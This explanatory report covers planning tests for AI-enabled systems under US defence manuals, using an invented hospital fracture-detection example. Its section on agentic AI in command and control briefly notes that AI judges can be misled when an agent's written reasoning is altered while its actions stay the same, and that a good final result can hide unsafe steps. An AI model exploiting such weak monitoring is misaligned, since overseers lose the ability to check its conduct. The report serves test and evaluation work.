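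The merger lets one event serve both groups, and the key has to mark where this is possible. Similarly, one round of reading the department's past X-rays tests the software alone and shows how many fractures clinicians miss without it.

AIRC's *Model Based TEMP Workshop Summary*, from a 2023 meeting of defence testers, describes the Evaluation Matrix, a companion table to the key. The key links evaluations to decisions, while the Evaluation Matrix links performance measures to the test data behind them. A claim-evidence matrix combines both sets of links in one table, which is practical for five claims but would be unmanageable for a fighter aircraft programme.

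Manual 5000.100 requires the key to list the programme's decisions and, for each one, the measures and the criteria the system has to meet before the programme moves on. The key must also identify the live data and simulation results that will be used for those measures, at every level from a small part to a group of systems working together. Because simulations can be wrong, the key must include the live data needed to check them.

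The measures fall under four headings. Effectiveness is whether units can accomplish the mission with the system. Suitability covers whether people can use it and keep it running, including reliability, training and workload. Survivability covers attacks on the system, and lethality covers the effect of weapons. A hospital can drop lethality, but it still needs effectiveness for C3 and survivability for part of C4.

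Elsewhere in the strategy, a table lists the organisation that must deliver each test plan, the dates, and the people who review and approve the plan. Each test event needs a stated purpose, a description of its conditions and users, a sample size where appropriate, and any conditions that must be met before it starts. The strategy's budget allocates money to specific tests by fiscal year.

The kind of conclusion testers may draw depends on the decision. For an interim decision, such as whether to continue development, data support only a preliminary view. For a decision to field the system or start full production, testers must determine whether it is effective and suitable. After fielding, they update that conclusion with data from each new release.

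For the Department of Defense's hypothetical chemical detector, described earlier, the data needed might depend on the decision. Laboratory samples could be enough to justify another year of development. Before the department fielded the detector, soldiers would need to use the finished device in a realistic exercise. If the manufacturer later fitted a new sensor, the testers would have to repeat any tests whose results it could affect.

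The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), the parent instruction, requires the main operational test to use trained operators, realistic combat conditions and equipment representative of what the troops will receive. Smaller assessments can support an early or limited fielding, but they cannot replace that test in major, software or business-system programmes. Contractor staff may take part only as much as they would in real operations. A hospital could easily apply this rule by keeping the vendor's engineers out of the pilot unless they will also be there afterwards.

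The instruction also calls for follow-on testing when the system, its surroundings or its threats change, and for more dynamic testing of AI-enabled systems. In practice, the cells for this testing tend to stay empty. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported on ten Pentagon AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after fielding, and officials on six said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

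Some of those projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample from the 378 AI uses that the Pentagon had reported by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. "Don't know" may mean only that nobody has written the plan yet. But monitoring needs an owner and a budget, which are easier to arrange before fielding.

The key also has practical weaknesses. Arndt, Crawford and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Based Test and Evaluation Master Plan Technical Introduction* that programmes keep it in spreadsheets with no links to requirements or risks, and that the larger test plan often goes out of date after approval and becomes "shelfware". They propose replacing the plan with digital models, so they have a reason to stress these faults, but one of them works in the Pentagon's operational test office. They also think much of a plan's value comes from the planning,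 when the people involved have to agree. A hospital with five claims can manage with a spreadsheet as long as somebody reopens it at each decision.

### What the strategy must contain for an AI-enabled system

The companion manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, numbered 5000.101, adds to all this. Under the Department of Defense rules, the strategy for such a system must do eleven things:

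1. Draw on two assessments: one of how much new testing the system needs, and one of how threats could disrupt its mission.
2. Include data cards, which record how people collected, processed, used and secured each dataset.
3. Describe how the team will build and maintain its test dataset and a separate, independent test dataset.
4. Include model cards, which summarise what a model can do, its limits and its measured performance.
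5. Give measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how the team will derive others to suit the mission.
6. Include simulations, and a strategy for checking them, to support testing of conditions that are rare or dangerous.
7. Set out how testers will evaluate people and machine working as a team.
8. Document that the system follows the Department's ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.
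9. Identify the measures that testers will have to evaluate again in service, as the system and the threats change.
10. Set out how testers will assess the safety of critical functions that depend on AI.
11. Include a monitoring plan that will pick up changes calling for more testing.

In the fifth item, recall is the share of real cases that a model catches, so C1 is a claim about recall. Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are correct. The fracture software in the earlier example has a recall of 90%, but its precision is only 50% because it raises as many false alarms as correct ones.

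Most of the eleven items require a document or a strategy, and none sets a pass mark. A programme could supply all of them and still have no test for its most important claim, so it also needs the key.

The third item is the easiest for others to copy. Developers use training data to build the model and validation data to tune it. Developers and testers share a test dataset for measuring the finished model. Only testers have access to the independent dataset, which shares no examples with the other three, includes unfamiliar and faulty inputs, and should grow over time.

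The X-ray department should treat its 5,000 past X-rays as an independent dataset and run the software on its own machines. If it sent the images to the vendor, the vendor might train the next version on them. That version would do well on those images whether or not it had improved, and the department would lose its best way to test C5.

Manual 5000.101 concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The Department promised to extend the manual when test procedures for those technologies matured. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the Department's new name, had entries up to July 2026 and included both manuals with their original date of December 2024 and no recorded change.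 The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, with entries up to April 2026, showed no replacement for the parent instruction.

Both manuals and the exclusion were therefore still in effect in the second half of 2026. Manual 5000.100 was partly out of date, however, because it refers to documents from a requirements process that the Department replaced in January 2026.

The exclusion matters more each year because the Pentagon now supplies generative AI to its staff through a department-wide platform, and the projects the GAO examined included agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps. Programmes can borrow the eleven items as a checklist for these systems, but they have no dedicated operational test manual.

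### How much earlier evidence to reuse

Repeating every test wastes money, and accepting the supplier's results leaves the buyer dependent on the supplier. For each decision, Manual 5000.100 has programmes assess how much independent testing they need and how much data they can take from earlier tests, and it suggests nine factors to consider.

Four of them concern the supplier and its tests: how closely the test environment reflected operations, whether the contractor and developers tested adequately, how good and extensive the contractor's support is, and how well the programme can see into the development process and the quality of the product. Three concern the programme's own preparation, which covers the quality of its requirements and fielding plans and how engaged users are. The last two are the system's complexity and how much a failure or compromise would matter.

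The manual does not weight these factors, so two teams could study the same system and reach different answers. A sensible reading is that complexity and the consequences of failure determine how much evidence the decision needs, and the other seven factors indicate how much to trust the existing evidence.

The vendor's fracture study scores poorly on most of them. It used images from other hospitals' machines and included no children, and the vendor has not shown how it built the software. During the pilot, clinicians will still read every image and radiologists will check them afterwards, so a failure would do limited harm. The study can therefore have some weight in the week-12 decision. It should have much less in week 28, when the radiologists' checks are about to end.

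The department also has to decide in advance whether it may add the vendor's cases to its own, because someone who chose to pool them after seeing the department's own result could persuade themselves that it was reasonable. Suppose the software flagged 460 of the 500 fractures in the department's past X-rays, or 92%, and 226 of the 240 in the vendor's study, or 94%. On the department's cases alone, C1 narrowly fails the stricter rule, which requires the low end of the range to reach 90%. Pooling the two gives 686 of 740, with a range of roughly 91% to 94%, and C1 passes. But C1 is a claim about this department, and it would pass only because of patients from other hospitals.

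### Writing access into the contract

A buyer can assess earlier evidence only if the supplier hands it over, so the buyer should secure access before signing the contract. For this reason, US programmes must include an early version of the test strategy in the request for proposals, the document that invites suppliers to bid. Bidders can then see how much testing the programme intends and include the cost of cooperating in their price. Once a supplier has won the contract, it can charge extra for access or refuse it.

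Besides the test plans and training-data records mentioned earlier, the contract must let testers obtain the contractor's test data and reports, attend its tests and design reviews, and receive a table that traces each of its tests to a requirement. Testers also need the contractor's plans for fixing any serious faults that government testing finds. For AI-enabled systems, under Manual 5000.101, testers and programme managers seek access to the models, including their trained parameters, and to the training and validation data and the training method, in enough detail to evaluate the developer's reported results.

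Contract terms for large language models developed separately. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that new Pentagon guidance lets buyers ask vendors for model documentation and, depending on the risk, for information about training and evaluations. Contractors have 15 business days to answer a notice about an output that may break the rules. Because the guidance is meant to enforce "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", it lets testers request useful documents but doesn't tell them how to judge whether a model can do a military job.

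An urgent-care department can fill its matrix without the vendor's trained parameters, which are valuable trade secrets that vendors are unlikely to share. It needs the vendor's results broken down by age group, permission to run the software on its own past images before buying, and the exact version and cut-off score behind every reported figure. For C5, it needs notice of each update and the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one. If the vendor refuses any of these, the department can mark the affected cells blank while it can still choose another supplier.

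### What the software pathway leaves out

Most custom software for the US military goes through the software acquisition pathway, a set of rules designed for frequent releases. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, tested whether those rules would give a programme office the guidance it needs for AI. They traced two invented programmes through the planning phase, one for an AI that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets, and the other for conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. Because the rules were the same for both, any guidance that worked for flight planning but failed for targeting pointed to a problem specific to AI.

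The guidance was rated on five concerns as explicit, partial or absent. Four were rated partial. Only testing was rated explicit, and only when supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office was included. An office that missed the supplementary guidance might test the AI as if it always gave the same output for the same input. For the flight planner, the ordinary rules were generally sufficient.

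For data, the core guidance sets no minimum content on the source of training data, the quality of labels, or the dataset version a programme used. For security, it requires no record connecting each release to its data, model and settings. Without one, investigators of a bad targeting recommendation might be unable to tell a software bug from poisoned training data. For maintenance, it gives no clear triggers for retraining or reauthorising a model whose performance drifts. For human oversight, it includes principles but requires no plan or review to check that operators can override the system.

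Lugo and Davis propose an AI branch of the pathway, with a compulsory data annex and stated triggers for monitoring, retraining and returning to an earlier version. Their ratings are the judgement of one analyst with experience of defence acquisition, and they cover planning for an imaginary programme rather than the record of real ones. The ratings are more useful for finding gaps than for measuring the harm they do.

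The gaps are also somewhat narrower than the ratings suggest, because the 20 documents that Lugo and Davis assessed do not include Manuals 5000.100 and 5000.101, which were already in force. Manual 5000.101 requires data cards, an evaluation of people and machine as a team, and a monitoring plan. It also requires the programme manager to set criteria for retesting after fielding, but it does not specify how much drift should trigger a test, and it does not help with generative AI.

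On the other hand, the omission supports the paper's main complaint, that programme offices have to piece together their duties from too many places. The parent instruction makes this harder by referring testers of AI-enabled systems to a manual numbered 5000.97. The official list contains no such manual, and the number belongs to an instruction on digital engineering.

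## Choosing the scenarios to test in

The X-ray department plans to run the software on 5,000 of its past X-rays and still has to choose which ones. If it takes them from a few ordinary weekdays, most will show adults' hands and ankles, and the software could do well without being tested on the images it is most likely to get wrong. To choose deliberately, the department needs a description of the operating envelope, the range of conditions, users and inputs for which the vendor claims the system works.

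### The envelope as a list of factors

The most practical description is a list of factors, meaning conditions that vary and could change the result, with a few values for each. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to write down all the relevant inputs and outputs, then build a table of tests that fits their time and equipment. In the invented department, the people to ask are the radiographers who take the images, the clinicians and the network manager. They might produce this list:

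| Factor | Values | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Child, adult under 65, 65 or over | Growing bones have gaps that can look like fractures, and old bones are often thin |
| Body part | Hand or wrist, rest of arm, leg or foot | The vendor may have trained on few elbows |
| Machine | Main room, older room, portable unit | Image quality differs |
| Cast | None, splint, plaster | Plaster hides fine detail |
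| Time of day | Day, evening, night | Tired staff position limbs badly, and the network slows down |

Grouping values like this assumes that the system treats everything in a group alike. Testers call such a group an equivalence class, and they save a lot of work by testing one member in place of the rest. "Leg or foot" puts toes and thighbones in one class, so the department should split it if early results differ between them. Cases near the edge of a class also need attention, such as a 15-year-old whose bones have nearly finished growing.

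The list of scenarios also needs limits. If the vendor's instructions exclude children under two and limbs with metal plates, for example, those exclusions set the limits.

### Common, harmful and out-of-bounds cases

A random sample of the year's X-rays contains each condition about as often as it occurs, so it is the right basis for C1, which concerns the software's overall rate in this department, but a poor way to examine rare conditions. Suppose the department sees 40 elbow fractures in children a year. A random 5,000 X-rays would include about ten of them. The software could miss all ten and still pass C1 comfortably by flagging 470 of the 500 fractures in the sample.

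For rare conditions, the department can weight its sample by harm. Children's elbow fractures are 2% of fractures, but if clinicians judge that missing one does ten times as much harm as missing any other fracture, these injuries account for about 17% of the potential harm and should get roughly that share of the testing. A test with 500 fractures would then need 85 children's elbow fractures, more than the department sees in two years, so somebody has to search older records. The factor of ten is an opinion, and two clinicians might give quite different figures, but writing it down lets them debate it.

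Because the tests oversample children, the overall result must be weighted by each group's share of the department's fractures. The matrix includes every child's X-ray from the year, so the tests on past images will cover about 400 adults' fractures and 400 children's. Suppose the software flags 94% of the adults' fractures and 80% of the children's. The plain average is 87%, which appears to miss C1's 90% mark. But children have only a fifth of the department's fractures, so the correct figure is 0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 80%, or 91.2%. The measured share therefore meets C1's mark, while C2, the claim about children, clearly fails.

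The department should also test some cases just outside the envelope, because busy staff will eventually submit them. These might include a toddler of 20 months, a leg with a metal plate, and a hip X-ray filed under the wrong body part. Accuracy matters less here than whether the software warns that it can't read the image. Under the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, testers evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. Cases where attackers push a system outside its envelope belong in security tests.

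The actual limits of a model's operating envelope can differ from those in its instructions. The autonomous systems guidebook describes tools that automatically find where a model's output changes rapidly, so that testers can concentrate their real-world tests there. The network manager could do something similar by hand, darkening copies of an image step by step until the flag disappears. If the flag disappears at an exposure that the portable unit often produces, the envelope is smaller than the vendor claimed.

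### Finding scenarios that nobody listed

A list of factors includes only those its writers thought of. Manual 5000.101 therefore bases the scope of testing partly on a mission-based risk assessment, in which planners identify what could endanger the users or the mission and quantify those risks where possible. The manual does not lay out the steps, but system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) provides a suitable procedure. STPA treats safety as a control problem, so it can find accidents in which every part worked as designed. The X-ray department could apply the guidebook's four steps as follows.

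The team begins by naming the losses it wants to prevent, the hazards that lead to them and the constraints that would rule out those hazards. Here the loss is harm from an untreated fracture, and the hazard is that a patient goes home before anyone notices it. One constraint is that no patient goes home based on an image the software has not finished reading.

Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram showing who or what controls what and what information comes back. The software sends flags to the clinician, who sends the patient home or to the plaster room. Information returns through the screen and, a day later, through the radiologist's report.

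The team then takes each control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the flag, these are:

- The software gives no flag when there is a fracture.
- It gives a flag when there is none.
- The flag comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The flag stays too long or goes too soon, for example by remaining on the screen when the next patient's image opens.

C1 covers the first of these, and its limit on false flags covers the second. None of the department's claims mentions timing.

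In the last step, the team works out how each unsafe action could come about. Suppose the network manager knows that the image archive runs its backup at 2 a.m. Three patients arrive at once during the backup, the software falls six minutes behind, and the clinician opens an image after two minutes. The screen looks the same whether the software has found nothing or has not started, so the clinician sends the patient home. The correct flag appears afterward, and a test of C1 would count it as a success. This could happen even with the easiest image in the archive, an adult's wrist from the main room. The scenario is easy to replay on a test copy of the system, and the department could ask the vendor to add a "still reading" message.

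The evidence that STPA finds things other methods miss is encouraging but limited. In a case study described in the guidebook, Bowers and Thomas's team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the aircraft had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the human and the machine, and these led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. One case cannot show how many of those issues would have caused an accident, or whether another team would have found the same ones. According to the guidebook, the quality of results varies widely with the skill of the people involved.

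STPA also does not produce probabilities or severities. To turn the list of scenarios into a risk assessment, the department has to estimate how often the backup coincides with a rush and how much harm would follow, and then rank the scenario against the others.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Software often fails on a combination of conditions even when it can handle each one alone. The department's five factors have three values each, which gives 243 combinations. Testing all of them properly would take more images than the department has, because some combinations occur once a year or never.

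Combinatorial testing covers every small group of values rather than every full combination. The most common version, pairwise testing, requires every pair of values from two different factors to appear in at least one test. NIST's example is a networked printing system with two operating systems, two browsers, two kinds of network and two times of day. There are 16 combinations, but five tests include every pair.

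The department has ten ways to choose two factors and nine pairs of values for each, so it needs to cover 90 pairs. A single test covers ten of them, so nine tests would suffice if no pair ever appeared twice. In fact the minimum is 11. Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues (2019), in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*, list that as the smallest possible number for five factors with three values. A table from a computer search, SBA Research's *Classification of (λ; y)-balanced CAs*, agrees, giving five as the largest number of three-value factors that 11 tests can cover. The following set works:

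| Test | Age | Body part | Machine | Cast | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adult under 65 | Hand or wrist | Main room | None | Day |
| 2 | Adult under 65 | Rest of arm | Portable | Plaster | Evening |
| 3 | Child | Hand or wrist | Older room | Plaster | Night |
| 4 | 65 or over | Rest of arm | Main room | Splint | Night |
| 5 | 65 or over | Leg or foot | Older room | None | Evening |
| 6 | Child | Leg or foot | Portable | Splint | Day |
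| 7 | Adult under 65 | Leg or foot | Older room | Splint | Night |
| 8 | 65 or over | Hand or wrist | Portable | Splint | Evening |
| 9 | Child | Leg or foot | Main room | Plaster | Evening |
| 10 | Child | Rest of arm | Portable | None | Night |
| 11 | 65 or over | Rest of arm | Older room | Plaster | Day |

A reader can check it by picking any two columns and finding all nine pairs. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of factors. Twenty factors with five values each have about 95 trillion combinations, but as few as 45 tests can cover every pair of values from different factors.

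Some combinations are impossible in real departments. If the older room closes at night, tests 3 and 7 cannot happen. Test 3 is the only one with a child's hand or wrist, so the planner can't delete it without moving the pairs that are still possible into other tests.

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three conditions at once. The five factors produce 270 triples, and these 11 tests include only 110 of them. No test has a child's elbow in plaster, for example, though children, elbows and plaster all appear. Hiess and Kampel (2025) report in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* that 33 tests are enough to cover every triple for six three-value factors, so 33 are also enough for five. Whether covering triples is sufficient depends on how many conditions must combine to make the system fail. Hiess and Kampel cite analyses of software failure reports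 in which most failures came from combinations of at most four to six parameters. Covering every group of four here would take at least 81 tests.

Those failure reports describe conventional software, in which a combination either triggers a bug or doesn't. An image model may flag one child's wrist and miss the next under identical conditions, so each row needs several images, and how many is a statistical question. The table also doesn't account for how often each combination occurs. Only the first row is an everyday case, so passing nine of the 11 rows would not estimate how well the model performs on the department's patients. Combinatorial tests are for finding weak spots, and the department still needs the random sample to test C1.

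### Keeping cases from the developer

A scenario is less useful for testing if the developer has already trained on it, so testers keep the independent test dataset to themselves. Under Manual 5000.101, the programme manager appoints a "trusted agent" to help the testers build and maintain it. In the X-ray department, a radiologist could fill this role. Keeping the developer's training examples out of the dataset is still difficult. If the hospital once gave images to a research archive, the vendor may have trained on them without knowing where they came from.

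The scenarios should include both cases that resemble the training data and out-of-distribution cases, which differ from anything the model learned from. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter on the US Air Force, calls it "a certainty" that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data.

People easily confuse the operating envelope, which is the range of cases the vendor promises the software will handle, with the training distribution, which is the range of cases the model was trained on. If the vendor trained mostly on adults, a child's wrist is inside the envelope but outside the distribution. A chest X-ray is outside both, and the software should refuse it. An adult's leg with a metal plate could be inside the distribution but excluded by the instructions.

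Manual 5000.101 suggests judging whether a test dataset is adequate by how similar it is to the training data and by whether it contains the interactions between features that occur in real operation. The second measure is close to pairwise coverage applied to data. If 84 of the department's 90 pairs occur in a normal year and its 5,000 X-rays contain 79 of those 84, the department can search its older records for the missing five.

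### When simulation can stand in for live testing

Some of those searches will fail. The department may have no X-ray from the portable unit of a child's foot in a splint, and nobody should X-ray a child just to complete a test set. Simulation can help fill such gaps, though the autonomous systems guidebook describes it as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. Simulators can run far more cases, but live tests are more realistic, so testers run some identical cases both ways and check that the results agree.

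The guidebook tells testers to compare variability as well as the mean, because a simulation can match real results on average and still be misleading. Suppose the department draws artificial plaster onto ordinary X-rays and wants to know whether the results can be trusted. It has records of 60 patients whose fractures the software flagged before the plaster went on and who were X-rayed again afterwards. The radiologist adds artificial plaster to each first image and compares the software's score with its score on the real second image. Real and artificial plaster lower the score by the same amount on average. But real plaster varies in thickness, so some scores fall much further, and nine of the 60 flags disappear. Artificial plaster removes only three. Anyone relying on the simulation would expect to lose 5% of flags when the true figure is 15%.

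A simulator has to meet several other conditions before its results can replace live ones. Where practical, it should run the actual software that will be deployed. Somebody other than the developer should control it, and testers should record its version, because a change to the simulator can change the results. The comparison with live data also has to cover the conditions in question. A comparison using sixty wrists from the main room doesn't show whether the simulator is accurate for the portable unit. If the vendor trained the model on the same artificial plaster, good results would show only that the training had worked on artificial plaster.

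A poor simulator is still useful for finding failures. If adding artificial plaster to an image removes a flag, the department can check for the same failure in a real image, but it learns very little if the flag remains.

### Systems whose tasks nobody can list

The tester could list the factors for the fracture detector in advance because it does one job on one kind of input. A general-purpose language model responds to whatever someone types. An AI agent, which can use tools such as databases, also chooses its next action.

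*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., August 2026) examines how existing test methods apply to AI agents that help direct military forces. This work includes planning, allocating units and tracking the situation. The Pentagon had launched an "Agent Network" for battle management in June and promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the US, Britain and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They worked out what the practices assume about the system under test, then compared those assumptions with seven properties of agents: persistent memory, shifting objectives, a growing set of connected tools, open-ended actions, choice of their own information sources, variation that accumulates from step to step, and delegation to other agents.

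They identified eight assumptions, and the properties of agents weaken all of them:

| What testers assume | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes that testers can sample | Agents put together new actions as they work |
| Testers can specify the inputs | Agents decide which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and systems are fixed | Tools and further agents can join after testing |
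| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective is fixed | Agents reorder priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents pass free-form text to each other, and plans that are sound separately can conflict |
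| A human can supervise | Agents act quickly, and operators can't keep an accurate picture of what they are doing |

The first row is a problem for equivalence classes. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes two reassignments of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other moves the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both in the class "unit reassignment", test only one and learn nothing about the other.

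Combinatorial tests also work less well for agents. A covering table needs a fixed list of factors, but an agent's list grows whenever it gains a tool. Even a fixed factor is hard to study. If the weather changes, for example, the agent may consult different sources, and the tester then can't tell whether the weather or the new information changed the result.

The study's argument is careful, but Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of methods and agents, without testing any agent. They had access only to public documents, so classified programmes may already have addressed them. Some of the assumptions were doubtful before agents arrived. For example, language models can give different answers to the same question even on settings that users expect to be repeatable. "Weakened" therefore seems the right word, but the size of the effect in a real command post is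 unknown.

As a partial remedy, Richard and colleagues suggest narrowing the claim. Makers of driverless cars declare an operational design domain, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, and testers sample scenarios from it. The testers can then claim coverage of that domain without listing everything a car might meet. Similarly, testers could evaluate a military agent for one stated role. Richard and colleagues concede that this transfers imperfectly, because a battlefield is harder to describe than a road and includes an enemy. They also want testers to judge the steps an agent took, since a good final answer can conceal an unsafe one, and they want software to enforce some rules before an action takes effect.

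Judging paths takes a lot of work, and using another AI model as the judge introduces errors. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, altering an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. They consider such judges better suited to sorting cases for human review than to certifying a system.

Suppose the X-ray vendor later offers an agent that reads the flags, looks up old records and books follow-up appointments. The department can't list everything the agent might do, but it can limit the agent to proposing appointments in one clinic's calendar and have the booking system refuse everything else, including cancellations. It can then write scenarios within that scope, such as two patients with the same name, a calendar that is offline, or an old record that contradicts the flag. Staff would run each scenario several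 times and check the steps as well as the final booking, because an agent that opened the wrong patient's record might still book the right appointment.

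## How much testing each claim needs

The X-ray department's matrix sets aside about 500 fractures for testing C1 and 400 for C2. Whether that is enough depends mostly on how far the software's true performance exceeds the required level. Twenty fractures would be too few to distinguish software that flags 90% of fractures from software that flags 95%, because a single miss changes the result by five points. The department can calculate a suitable sample size before testing.

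### From a threshold to a number of fractures

The calculation needs four numbers. The acceptance threshold for C1 is 90%. The department also needs a guess at the true rate, say 95%. It then decides how often it will tolerate approving software whose true rate is only 90%, here 5% of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided error because it counts only mistakes in the software's favour. The last number is the power, the chance that software as good as the guess will pass, here 80%. The usual formula is

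n = [(z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the threshold and p₁ the guessed true rate. The values z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 are the points on a bell curve that cut off 5% and 20% of it. For C1,

n = [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.218) / 0.05]² ≈ 183.3,

which rounds up to 184 fractures. One X-ray in ten shows a fracture, so the department would collect them in about 1,840 consecutive X-rays, or five weeks. Those X-rays would include some 1,650 normal ones, which is plenty for checking the limit on false flags.

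C2 has the same threshold and also needs 184 fractures, but all of them must be in children. Only a fifth of the X-rays are of children. If children's X-rays show fractures as often as adults' do, the department needs 9,200 consecutive X-rays, which takes over five months to collect.

These numbers are very sensitive to the guess, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the guess and the threshold.

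| True share of fractures flagged | Fractures needed | Time to collect, all patients | Time to collect, children only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 184 | 5 weeks | 24 weeks |
| 93% | 558 | 15 weeks | 73 weeks |
| 92% | 1,303 | 34 weeks | 169 weeks |

The department should therefore base its guess on the weakest performance it would still be glad to buy, not on the vendor's brochure. Using past X-rays avoids the wait, but radiologists still need time to read them. The archive also has just 400 children's fractures, a full year's supply, and they give 80% power only if the software's true rate for children is about 93.5% or higher.

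The formula uses a bell-curve approximation, so its result is worth checking against the exact binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of misses. If the true rate is 90%, the chance of 11 or fewer misses in 184 fractures is 3.8%, and the chance of 12 or fewer is 6.7%. To keep the chance of passing such software under 5%, the department can allow at most 11 misses. Software with a true rate of 95% would then pass 78.8% of the time, slightly below the target.

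A smaller test does better. With 179 fractures and the same limit of 11 misses, the error is 4.9% and the power is 81.3%. The larger test's five extra fractures give good software more chances to miss one without raising the number of misses allowed. For C2, collecting the 179 fractures still takes more than five months.

The 5% and 80% are also choices. The ranges quoted earlier for the vendor's study and the past X-rays allow a 2.5% error at each end, and using that stricter standard here would raise the 184 to 239. C3 needs a separate calculation because both clinicians and images vary.

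### Claims that allow almost no failures

Some claims concern failures that should hardly ever happen. Suppose the department decides that C4 holds if fewer than 1 in 1,000 altered images silently lose their flags. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

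(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 100 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Getting the upper limit below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, or 2,995 by the exact formula.

Software that satisfies the claim can also fail this test. If the true rate were 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, the software would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. A test that allows one failure needs about 4,700 trials to support the same claim, and one that allows two needs about 6,300. The department should choose one of these tests before it starts, because adding trials each time a failure turns up raises the chance of a wrong approval.

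The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the inputs the software will receive. That is reasonable for images damaged by a faulty network, but not for attacks, because an attacker would look for an alteration that works.

### The 275 million miles

The safety of self-driving cars is a well-known example of a claim that no one could test fully in advance. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate it. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the clean-run formula, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's fleet of 55 cars drove about 1.3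 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

That calculation is the easier case because it assumes no deaths at all. Showing that the cars were 20% better than human drivers, with 80% power, would take 11 billion miles and about 500 years. If they were only 5% better, it would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock point out that the problem gets worse as the cars improve, because safer cars produce fewer events to count.

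The number of miles needed depends on the outcome measured and the standard of proof. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components, and at that level the 275 million miles needed for deaths falls to about 64 million. Testing that the cars are no more than slightly worse than human drivers can also take fewer miles, if everyone first agrees on what "slightly" means.

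Ten years later, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has almost reached that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own analysis, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three crashes instead of 58. This is strong evidence, but it does not complete RAND's test, which used the death rate on all roads. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and its human comparison leaves out freeways. More importantly, the cars covered most of those miles while already carrying the public. Waymo says it judges whether its cars are ready by other means, which it sets out in a safety case.

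Researchers outside the company have measured more frequent events. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024 and found that the driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police. To make the comparison fair, they read the narrative of every reported incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They concluded that reading narratives by hand cannot keep up as fleets grow. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that studies of crash rates can also cover only operators that publish their mileage.

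Whoever writes an evidence plan should work out early how many trials each claim needs. If a claim needs more trials than anyone can run before deployment, they should say so in the plan, name the more frequent outcome that testers will measure in the meantime, and limit the first deployment accordingly. In the X-ray department's pilot, for example, radiologists check every image afterwards.

### Test items that are not independent

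All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the 184 fractures come from patients who were each X-rayed twice. If the software misses a faint fracture in the first image, it will probably miss it in the second. Statisticians often correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of related items in each group and r is how strongly their results agree, from 0 to 1. With two images per patient and r = 0.5, the department needs 276 images, from 138 patients.

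The effect on C4 could be much larger. If the network staff made 30 altered copies of each of 100 X-rays, they would have 3,000 trials. But if all the copies of an image tend to succeed or fail together, the test provides only about as much evidence as 100 independent trials, and a test with no failures puts the upper limit on the failure rate near 3% instead of 0.1%.

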